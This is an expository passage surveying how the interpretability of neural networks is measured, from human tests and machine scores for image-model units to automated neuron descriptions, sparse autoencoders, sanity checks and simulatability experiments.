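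Zimmermann and colleagues picked nine trained models so that they could compare several aspects of design and training:

| What varies | Models |
|---|---|
| Size | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million weights) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of layer | ViT-B (a transformer), ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each with 1 million images or with 400 million beforehand (the "CLIP" versions) |
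| Robust training | ResNet-50, with and without it |

Zimmermann and colleagues drew 767 units at random and recruited more than 1,900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These people gave 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks that excluded people who rushed, took very long or missed obvious questions. That left 30 answers for each unit in each version of the test.

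People scored about 80% on all nine models when the references were photographs, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and people scored slightly lower on the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. Training on 400 million images didn't raise people's average score either, although the later layers of both CLIP models were easier to interpret than the early ones.

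Synthetic images helped people less than photographs did on every model that Zimmermann and colleagues tested with both. They left the transformers out of the synthetic version because there is no accepted way to generate synthetic images for them. With synthetic images as references, the ResNet-50 trained for robustness significantly outscored every other model except GoogLeNet, but it had no such lead with photographs. The experiment used one trained model of each kind, so it can't measure how much the scores would vary between training seeds.

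Zimmermann and colleagues then gave people a harder version of the task for units in ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. The reference images stayed the same, but the two new photographs no longer came from the extremes of the unit's activity. In the easiest of the new versions, they came from the 99th percentile. ImageNet has over a million photographs, so more than 10,000 activate the unit even more strongly. People's scores still dropped sharply, and with synthetic images they fell almost to chance. Scores dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people had found easy at first did not reliably stay easy.

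The harder task would be unfair if a unit's strongest responses were a separate kind of behaviour from its moderately strong ones. Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign of this, as activity had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. The 80% figure therefore describes how well people understand a unit's most extreme responses. They understand the rest of its behaviour much less well, and the rest matters more for explaining an ordinary decision, because few inputs drive a unit to its extreme.

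### Replacing the people with a program

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, NeurIPS 2024) presents a cheaper alternative, the machine interpretability score. A program answers the same two-choice questions by measuring how alike the images look. It uses DreamSim, a set of neural networks that its developers adjusted to match people's judgements of similarity.

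For a photograph *q*, let *s*(*q*, *E*₊) be its average similarity to the strongly activating references and *s*(*q*, *E*₋) its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The program computes

Δ(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*₊) − *s*(*q*, *E*₋)

*p* = σ(*k* [Δ(*q*₊) − Δ(*q*₋)])

where *q*₊ is the photograph that activates the unit strongly and *q*₋ is the other. The function σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5, and *k* is a constant that sets how fast a difference in similarity turns into confidence. The machine interpretability score is the average of *p* over 20 questions about the same unit.

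Suppose *q*₊ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong set and 0.3 to the weak set, so Δ is 0.3. For *q*₋ the similarities are 0.35 and 0.45, so Δ is −0.1. With *k* = 5, *p* is σ(5 × 0.4), or 0.88. If each photograph were equally similar to both sets, *p* would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel fitted only the constant *k* to the human answers, using 5% of the units. The machine scores then ranked the models almost exactly as people had, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of averages. For individual units the correlation was 0.80. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate that it could not have exceeded about 0.82, because the human scores are imprecise with only 30 answers for each unit.

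They also tested whether the program could predict how well people would do on units that nobody had yet examined. From these units, they took the 42 with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The highest scores averaged 0.99, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. A new group of 236 people did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen units and worst on the low-scoring units, as the program had predicted. This is strong evidence that the program can stand in for people on the easy version of the task, which uses the extremes of each unit's activity.

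Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel could then score more than 70 million units in 835 image models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet came first again. It scored above ResNet, the reverse of their order in *Network Dissection*, which counts how many different labelled concepts a layer covers rather than measuring how recognisable the average unit is.

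More accurate models tended to have lower machine scores, with a correlation of around −0.5. The best units were about equally readable in every model, so most of the difference between models came from their worst units. In some models, the worst units formed a separate group that scored little better than chance. Among convolutional and linear layers, wider ones scored higher.

One experiment followed a ResNet-50 through 100 rounds of training. The average score was above 0.5 before training, jumped to about 0.93 after one round, and then declined as the model became more accurate. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suspect that the network first learns simple detectors that are easy to recognise, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If they are right, ranking models by this score alone would favour networks that have had very little training.

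### Scoring a description in words

For language models, researchers usually want a written description of each unit, and they use other language models both to write it and to test it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, treat it as the standard method. It has four steps:

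1. Run the network on a large body of text, record the unit's activity at every token, and collect passages where the activity is strongest.
2. Show some of these passages, with the activity marked, to a language model and have it write a short description of what activates the unit.
3. Give the description to a language model along with passages that played no part in writing it, and have it predict the unit's activity at each token.
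4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activity. Bills and colleagues used the correlation between the two, so a perfect description scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

The result is the automated interpretability score. As an example, suppose a neuron's recorded activity on the words "she repaid the loan early" is 0, 4, 0, 9 and 0, and two candidate descriptions lead to different predictions:

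| | she | repaid | the | loan | early | Correlation with recorded activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded activity | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Predicted from "words about debt" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Predicted from "verbs" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The first description gets a high score even though the prediction for "repaid" is twice the recorded value, because a correlation mostly depends on whether the predictions rise and fall with the recorded values. A real test uses many passages, and researchers average the scores over units or report the share of units above some cut-off.

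The choice of test passages matters a great deal. Zhang and Wang imagine a unit that responds only to mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. In 1,000 randomly chosen tokens, the chance of seeing neither is about 90%. If neither appears, the unit is inactive throughout the test, which then can't distinguish a correct description from a wrong one.

Testing a description only on passages with strong activity can also hide part of what the unit responds to. If Socrates activates the unit more strongly than Los Angeles does, the strongest passages may all be about Socrates. The description "mentions of Socrates" would then score well, even though the unit also responds to Los Angeles. The two-choice task had the same limitation, as people could recognise the extremes and little else.

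### Neurons or learned features

The unit in Zhang and Wang's example is polysemantic: it responds to several unrelated things. For years the leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts. On this view, describing individual neurons is hopeless, and researchers should look for better parts to describe.

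The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. It computes the strength *f*ᵢ of each feature from the layer's activity and rebuilds that activity as

rebuilt activity = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

where each *d*ᵢ is a fixed pattern of activity across the layer and *b* is a constant. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the number of active features small. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders, with between 4,000 and 128,000 features each. Researchers can put these features through the same description test as neurons.

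Early comparisons on language models favoured learned features over individual neurons. In 2023, a rater at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. For an image model, however, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference in machine interpretability scores between the original layer and two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

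Zhang and Wang argue that the usual way of averaging also makes learned features look easier to describe than they are. They define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activity of all the features. In the sparse autoencoders they evaluated, the ten most frequently active features typically made up 7.8% of the activity, and in some cases over 30%. The most dominant features were systematically harder to describe than the others.

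Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 1,000 features, and ten of them make up 30% of the activity. If those ten score 0.3 and the rest score 0.8, the plain average is 0.795. Weighting each feature by its share of the activity gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. The plain average is close to the score of a typical feature, while the weighted average better reflects how much of the layer's activity a person could account for. Architectures could rank differently under the two averages.

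A sparse autoencoder, like a surrogate tree, is fitted to imitate the network, so a high score for its features may partly reflect the autoencoder rather than the network. A comparison of two architectures would then depend on how well the sparse autoencoder for each was trained.

### Are neurons cleaner than researchers believed?

Several studies in 2026 examined neurons again. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of parts as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace circuits. In October, Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project on automated descriptions, made the much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for most polysemantic neurons.

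The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as responding to V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron is also active for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

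The machine interpretability score may underrate neurons like this one. Two words are enough to describe the neuron, but a cat's face and the corner of a pool table don't look much alike overall, so a program that compares overall similarity might rate it as hard to interpret.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative direction of a neuron's activity, and the two are counted separately. In Cammarata's account, neurons looked messy because a neuron picks up related jobs during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

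The 2023 project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 90%, because they come from different models and the 1.7% is a share of neurons, while the 90% is a share of poles. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *I Can See Everything*, while welcoming the work. A closer comparison comes from GPT-2 XL, the 307,200-neuron model that the 1.7% describes. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

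The share depends on how weak an activation a researcher still considers and on whether closely related uses count as one job, and Cammarata's essay presents it as only a rough indication. Two researchers could agree on everything that activates a neuron and still disagree about whether it has one job or two. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Cammarata's and splits a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings, such as words that express causes and the use of prepositions.

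Cammarata's results on image models are more relevant to comparing architectures. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, with the same training data and model size. So architecture can affect how easy neurons are to interpret. This seems to conflict with the two-choice task and the machine score, on which GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) did as well as any model or better. The tests can disagree because they cover different layers and measure different things, and one hard-to-interpret layer only modestly affects an average over the whole network.

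*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested neuron descriptions in several ways, including the prediction of activity, and examined whether weak activity matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) highlights one finding from that study, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. If a language model's output depends mostly on strong activations, a test that uses only those misses less than the harder two-choice tasks suggest. However, those tasks used image models, and the experiments did not measure how much moderate activity contributes to the output.

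### What a unit adds to the output

All the scores so far concern what activates a unit. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, think the objection that neurons respond to unrelated things points to a problem with looking only at what activates them. In a language model, a neuron multiplies its activity by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the running total from which the model chooses the next word. Shone and Dunlap therefore ask what a neuron contributes when it is active.

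One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two questions whose answers are John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Judged by its inputs alone, it is a textbook polysemantic neuron, and the automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John. A description could therefore get a high automated interpretability score while leaving out the neuron's effect on the answer.

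Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Their figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, but both suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers thought in 2023. Shone and Dunlap looked at one input at a time, so a neuron that means different things in different contexts can still be counted as having one meaning.

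### From readable parts to an explained decision

Even if people could describe every neuron in the network, the descriptions wouldn't explain why the loan applicant was refused, because they don't specify how much each neuron contributed to the decision. Suppose everybody agrees that neuron 31 in the loan network responds when the requested loan is large compared with the applicant's income. For one applicant, its activity is 2 and its weight in the last layer is 0.1, so it adds 0.2 to the estimated risk. Another neuron, which nobody can describe, has an activity of only 0.5 but a weight of 3, so it adds 1.5. The bank could truthfully report that neuron 31 was active and still mislead the applicant about why it refused the loan.

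*DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (The Register, 2018) reports an experiment in which DeepMind researchers deleted neurons from image networks, singly and in groups, and measured how much worse the networks performed. Deleting the easily interpreted neurons, such as those that respond to cats, made little difference. A score that counts such neurons may therefore be counting parts that the network can do without.

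Even when most neurons are readable, a decision may also depend on some that are not. If 90% are readable and a decision depends on 20 of them, chosen independently, the chance that all 20 are readable is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real decisions may depend on more. Shone and Dunlap report that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person could read the explanation, but it would be long.

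Some evidence suggests that readable neurons matter to a model's behaviour. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons selected by what activates them and what they contribute generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's contribution to the running total also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

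Nanda's remaining worry, reported in Hindustan Times, is that accurate descriptions of individual neurons would not reveal harm that comes from combinations of them. For example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could play a part in something harmful when it is active together with one that represents socks.

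## How do we know that a measure tracks explainability?

Suppose a bank has two loan networks, and an explainability measure scores one 0.7 and the other 0.8. The scores help the bank choose only if the network with 0.8 is easier to explain. Checking this is hard because nobody has an independent record of why a network made a decision. Hedström and colleagues call this the challenge of unverifiability. They argue that without correct explanations to compare against, researchers cannot establish a measure's validity (whether it measures the intended quality). Researchers can still study its reliability (whether it gives consistent results under consistent conditions).

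Researchers have tried four ways to get around the problem. They build cases where they know the right explanation in advance, replace a network's weights with random ones to see whether the score changes, compare measures with one another, and check whether explanations help people predict what a model will do.

### Images with a known answer

Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, wrote a program that draws simple pictures of cells and, for each one, the heat map that a correct explanation should produce. The ten classes include a plain round cell, a round cell with a bar across it, one with a plus sign, and an empty background. This heat map gives 0.9 to the pixels that distinguish the class, 0.4 to the rest of the cell and 0 to the background. Tjoa and Guan adapted three convolutional networks to 6,400 of these pictures, reached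 accuracies between 95% and 99%, and compared nine explanation methods by recall and precision. Recall is the share of the correct pixels that a map marks, and precision is the share of the marked pixels that are correct. If the bar covers 100 pixels and a map marks 80, of which 60 lie on the bar, recall is 0.6 and precision is 0.75. These scores are a much stricter test than the pointing game, which depends on a single pixel.

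The program determines which pixels distinguish the classes, but the network may not use all of them. A network could recognise the plus sign from its vertical stroke alone, since none of the other round cells has one. A faithful map would then omit the horizontal stroke and score lower on recall. Tjoa and Guan accept that there may be no unambiguous way to draw the ideal maps. Hedström and colleagues say that correct explanations require perfect knowledge of the model.

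Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, got closer by measuring what the network responds to. They generated 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because they control the drawing program, they can remove a bird's beak and record how far the network's output for the species falls. They also trained the network on birds with missing parts so that a beakless bird would be a familiar kind of input, a safeguard that removal tests on photographs lack.

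To score an explanation, Hesse and colleagues add up the attributions within each part and compare the ranking of the parts with the ranking of the falls:

correctness = 1/2 + ρ/2

where ρ is the rank correlation, averaged over the test images. Suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, feet and eyes lowers the output by 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0. An explanation that swaps the beak and the wings has ρ = 0.9 and scores 0.95. One that swaps the beak and the eyes has ρ = −0.6 and scores 0.2, and a random order averages 0.5.

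The drop in a network's output when a part is removed only approximates that part's true importance. If a network can rely on either the beak or the tail, removing one alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues assume that each part acts separately and acknowledge that this need not hold for a real network. They also report each network's accuracy and whether it ignores background objects, because if a network responded to the whole image, an explanation map that highlights everything would look right.

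In tests of 24 combinations of network and explanation method, all the methods were weak on correctness. They tended to find the important parts but could not reliably rank them.

A dataset like this tests explanation methods directly, but it tests a measure only if somebody checks whether the measure ranks the methods in the same order as the known answers do. Hesse and colleagues give one such comparison. Earlier pixel-level evaluations had favoured taking the absolute values of integrated gradients, but doing so slightly lowered the average score on the birds. This is a small difference in a single case, but it suggests that pixel-level measures can favour the wrong version of a method. The two linear models that Edin and colleagues used to criticise AOPC are another known-answer test, which plain AOPC fails and normalised AOPC passes.

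### Randomising the network

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so an explanation of a trained network should change when those weights are replaced with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, turned this into a test. For the function *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient explanation is the pair (*w*₁, *w*₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. For a deep network, the researcher randomises the layers one after another until no learned weights remain, or randomises only one layer, and then compares the new heat map with the original, for example by the rank correlation of their pixels.

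A related test trains the network on shuffled labels. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), the network then has to memorise noise, and its maps should look unlike those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that hardly depended on the weights or the labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), both had done well on other metrics. This is evidence against those metrics too, because a map that hardly depends on the network should not score well as an explanation of it.

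The randomisation test can mislead when a picture contains only one object. The maps of a trained network and of a random one may both trace the object's outline, so their similarity is weak evidence against the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label, and they looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. A method may therefore fail the randomisation test because of the pictures rather than a fault in the method.

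Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to descriptions of a network's parts. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights. Some of the models were fully trained, while others had either their weights from before training or random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation and no description of a feature should work.

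One study compared autoencoder features from trained and random transformers, sampling 100 features per autoencoder. A language model described each feature and then judged whether tokens marked in new passages fitted the description, a procedure known as fuzzing. In the largest model tested, the scores for trained and random transformers overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions scored lower in the smallest models, and earlier researchers at Anthropic had found a clear gap in a one-layer transformer. The score therefore stops separating trained from untrained networks at the sizes people are more likely to use.

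Heap and colleagues suspect that text already has a structure that random weights preserve. Many features of the random transformers responded to a single token. A feature that responds only to "loan" is very easy to describe, but we learn nothing from the description about how a network weighs a loan against income. They measured how widely a feature's activity is spread over tokens by its entropy, which is 0 if all the activity falls on "loan" and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it is split equally among "loan", "debt", "mortgage" and "credit". The entropy rose in the deeper layers of trained transformers but not in those of random ones. A researcher who reported entropy next to the score would notice this difference between trained and random transformers.

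Whether a score should fall when a network's weights are random depends on what it measures. The gradient of a random linear function explains that function perfectly, so a measure of faithfulness need not fall. It also hardly changed when Fel and colleagues damaged their networks. The automated interpretability score is a problem only for researchers who treat it as evidence of what a network has learned, but many do. The machine interpretability score for image models did better as evidence of learning, since it rose sharply in a ResNet-50's first round of training.

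### Do the measures agree?

Metrics that are supposed to measure faithfulness should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, checked this for 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, which they class as 11 of faithfulness, six of stability and three of brevity. They tested 7,560 combinations in all, using photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, with two convolutional networks and a transformer for each kind of data.

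For each explanation method, Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks it received from the metrics were closer together than random ranks would be. If five faithfulness metrics rank a method 2, 3, 3, 4 and 2 out of 17, they agree. If they rank it 1, 16, 8, 12 and 3, the ranks look random. On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases about three methods, all variants of SHAP. For four others, including DeepLIFT and a method that hides parts of the image, they agreed in only about 27% of cases. At the threshold the study used, about 10% of cases would show agreement by chance.

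Disagreement was about the same for every architecture and dataset, so switching to a different network won't avoid it. In removal tests, it comes partly from the value that replaces the missing pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines this choice of value for the insertion and deletion tests.

Agreement between metrics can also mislead. The three metrics of brevity nearly always agreed, and they ranked Grad-CAM and similar methods among the most complex, although these maps look less noisy and more localised than the rest to Klein and colleagues. All three metrics treat every pixel separately, so they score a smooth patch of 500 pixels over a dog's head as more complex than 50 pixels scattered over the lawn. They agree because they all assume that pixels can be treated this way, which is probably wrong for large images.

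Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics, taking the median score over models and datasets, ranking the explanation methods on each metric, and reporting how much the ranks vary. This is sensible for choosing an explanation method, but it can't help to choose an architecture, because taking the median over models removes the differences between architectures.

Hedström and colleagues instead examine one metric at a time. They disturb the input or the weights slightly, so that the network's decision stays the same, and then severely, so that the decision changes. A good metric should barely react to the slight disturbance and should react strongly to the severe one. They check both the scores themselves and the rankings, which gives four numbers between 0 and 1, and average them. For pixel-flipping, a removal test, one type of disturbance gave (0.52 + 0.69 + 0.71 + 0.57)/4, or 0.62,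 and the other gave 0.77. These are some of the results on ImageNet, averaged over the two types:

| Metric | What it measures | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | Faithfulness | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness | 0.48 |
| Weight randomisation | Dependence on the weights | 0.70 |
| Gini index | Brevity | 0.64 |
| Entropy | Brevity | 0.56 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Stability | 0.61 |
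| Pointing game | Placement | 0.54 |

No metric came near 1, but the scale makes that difficult. One of the four numbers is an average p-value, and p-values average about 0.5 when two sets of scores differ only by chance. Even an excellent metric would therefore tend to lose about an eighth of the total.

The two faithfulness metrics are far apart, at 0.70 and 0.48, so a researcher who picks one at random may get a much noisier metric. After severe disturbances, the pointing game gave a lower score in only 20% of comparisons for one type of disturbance and 3% for the other, partly because an image that was already a miss cannot score any lower. Still, a placement score can stay the same while the network behind the map changes completely.

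### How steady are automated scores?

Automated interpretability scores take more steps to produce than most measures, since one language model writes each description and another tests it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much the details of this procedure affect the result. They used sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features per experiment. They changed one thing at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of passages from it, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions.

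They compared four scores. Simulation is the original procedure, which predicts a feature's activity at every token. In detection, a language model decides which passages activate the feature. Fuzzing uses marked tokens, as in Heap and colleagues' experiment, and purity measures whether strong activity occurs only where the described concept does. To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation:

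ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If features differ from one another with a variance of 0.03, and one feature's score varies from run to run with a variance of 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues call values above 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
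|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model writing the descriptions | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording a description rarely matters, except in fuzzing. But drawing different passages from the same collection makes simulation and purity almost completely unreliable, and the ten best features in one draw overlap with the ten best in another about as often as they would by chance. Some sensitivity to the collection may be legitimate, because a feature for legal language should behave differently on computer code. But such differences can't explain the poor reliability between two collections of general web text.

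Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three autoencoder designs. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the collection of text accounted for 50%. Their paper uses "architecture" to mean the design of the autoencoder, not of the language model, so the result does not directly concern comparisons between networks. But it does mean that researchers comparing two networks should at least use the same texts, draws and describing model for both, and repeat the comparison with several draws.

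Averages over many features are steadier than the scores of single features, which helps when comparing whole networks. But the average simulation score for Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four text collections.

A score can also be steady without measuring how well a description explains a feature. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website about the features of language models. Each passage that activates a feature is 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of these passages the feature is most active on the middle token. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read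 the descriptions.

Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the site's code. When the uncertain positions were drawn at random instead, the rule still scored 0.880. A rule that only counts the marks, and does not depend on those positions, scored 0.969. In OpenAI's 2023 data, the clue is the order of the passages. The release lists each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first, and predicting activity only on those five gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions.

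This makes the absolute score weak evidence about the quality of a description. GPT-4 could not have exploited the order of the passages, because it was not shown that order, and Chen found little sign that the scorers on Neuronpedia followed the middle token, though few cases could have shown this. Rankings of features may be more reliable. For 49 features, the scores on the stored passages and on newly cut ones had a rank correlation of 0.73, although the stored passages gave higher scores for 44 of them.

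Chen's remedy is to cut passages at random positions and repeat the test with shuffled descriptions, so that each feature gets another feature's description. On these passages, a commercial scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion weights reached 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore carry information, and the gap between the real and shuffled scores measures it better than the real score alone.

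### Can people predict the model?

The most direct test is whether people who have seen explanations understand the model better. Simulatability makes this measurable, because a person who understands a model should be able to predict its output. The experiments need careful controls, and Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built theirs around four:

- People predict the model's output on cases other than the ones explained. LIME's explanation includes a predicted probability, so otherwise they could simply read off the answer.
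- They first make the same predictions without explanations, which gives a baseline.
- The model is right on half of the cases and wrong on the other half, so people can't do well by giving the correct answer to the original task.
- They must answer every question, so a method can't look good by covering only the easy cases.

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and another predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its output on new ones. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered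 version of the case, with and without an explanation of the original output.

Only two of the improvements were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the personal data by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%. A method that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from a baseline of about 63%. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons in all, and at the 5% level about one would look significant by chance, so even these two results are somewhat uncertain. The margins of error were around 10 points, so other methods may have helped by amounts too small for the experiment to detect.

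They also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model decided as it did. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range is compatible with no relationship, so ratings are a poor substitute for testing people.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment on images, with 1,150 people recruited online. Each participant saw five images with the network's decisions and heat maps, then predicted its decisions on seven new images without heat maps, and repeated this twice with new examples. One group saw no heat maps. Another saw maps of whatever stands out in an image, computed without the network, in case the mere presence of a map made people pay more attention. Colin and colleagues define the usefulness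 of an explanation method as

utility = accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without

averaged over the three rounds. For telling huskies from wolves, people trained with Grad-CAM were 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% accurate, and people trained without maps 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, with an average of 1.34.

| Explanation method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
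|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Hiding parts of the image | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradients times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Maps that ignore the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky network had learned to judge by the background, such as snow or grass, and heat maps make that easy to notice. The gains were smaller on leaves from two plant families, which lay people can't normally tell apart, and three methods were significantly better than no explanation. No method helped on photographs of two fox species that the network often confused.

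Colin and colleagues then compared utility with faithfulness, measured by deletion. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful to people. This is the strongest evidence against using removal tests as a stand-in for what people understand. It does not show that faithfulness is unimportant, because deletion tests the network on altered images unlike those it was trained on, and a better measure of faithfulness might track utility more closely.

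Faithful maps may also fail because they show which regions influenced the network's decision, but not which features of those regions mattered. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, a person still doesn't know whether the network responds to their size, shape or colour. Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A map's complexity, which they estimated by how well it compresses, was only weakly linked to its utility.

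### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers increasingly let another model make the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains an agent of the same architecture as the original model to predict its outputs, and uses the agent's improvement with explanations to estimate how useful they would be to people. The agent also receives explanations of the test cases, which Hase and Bansal's first control rules out, so some of the improvement may come from explanations that give away the answer.

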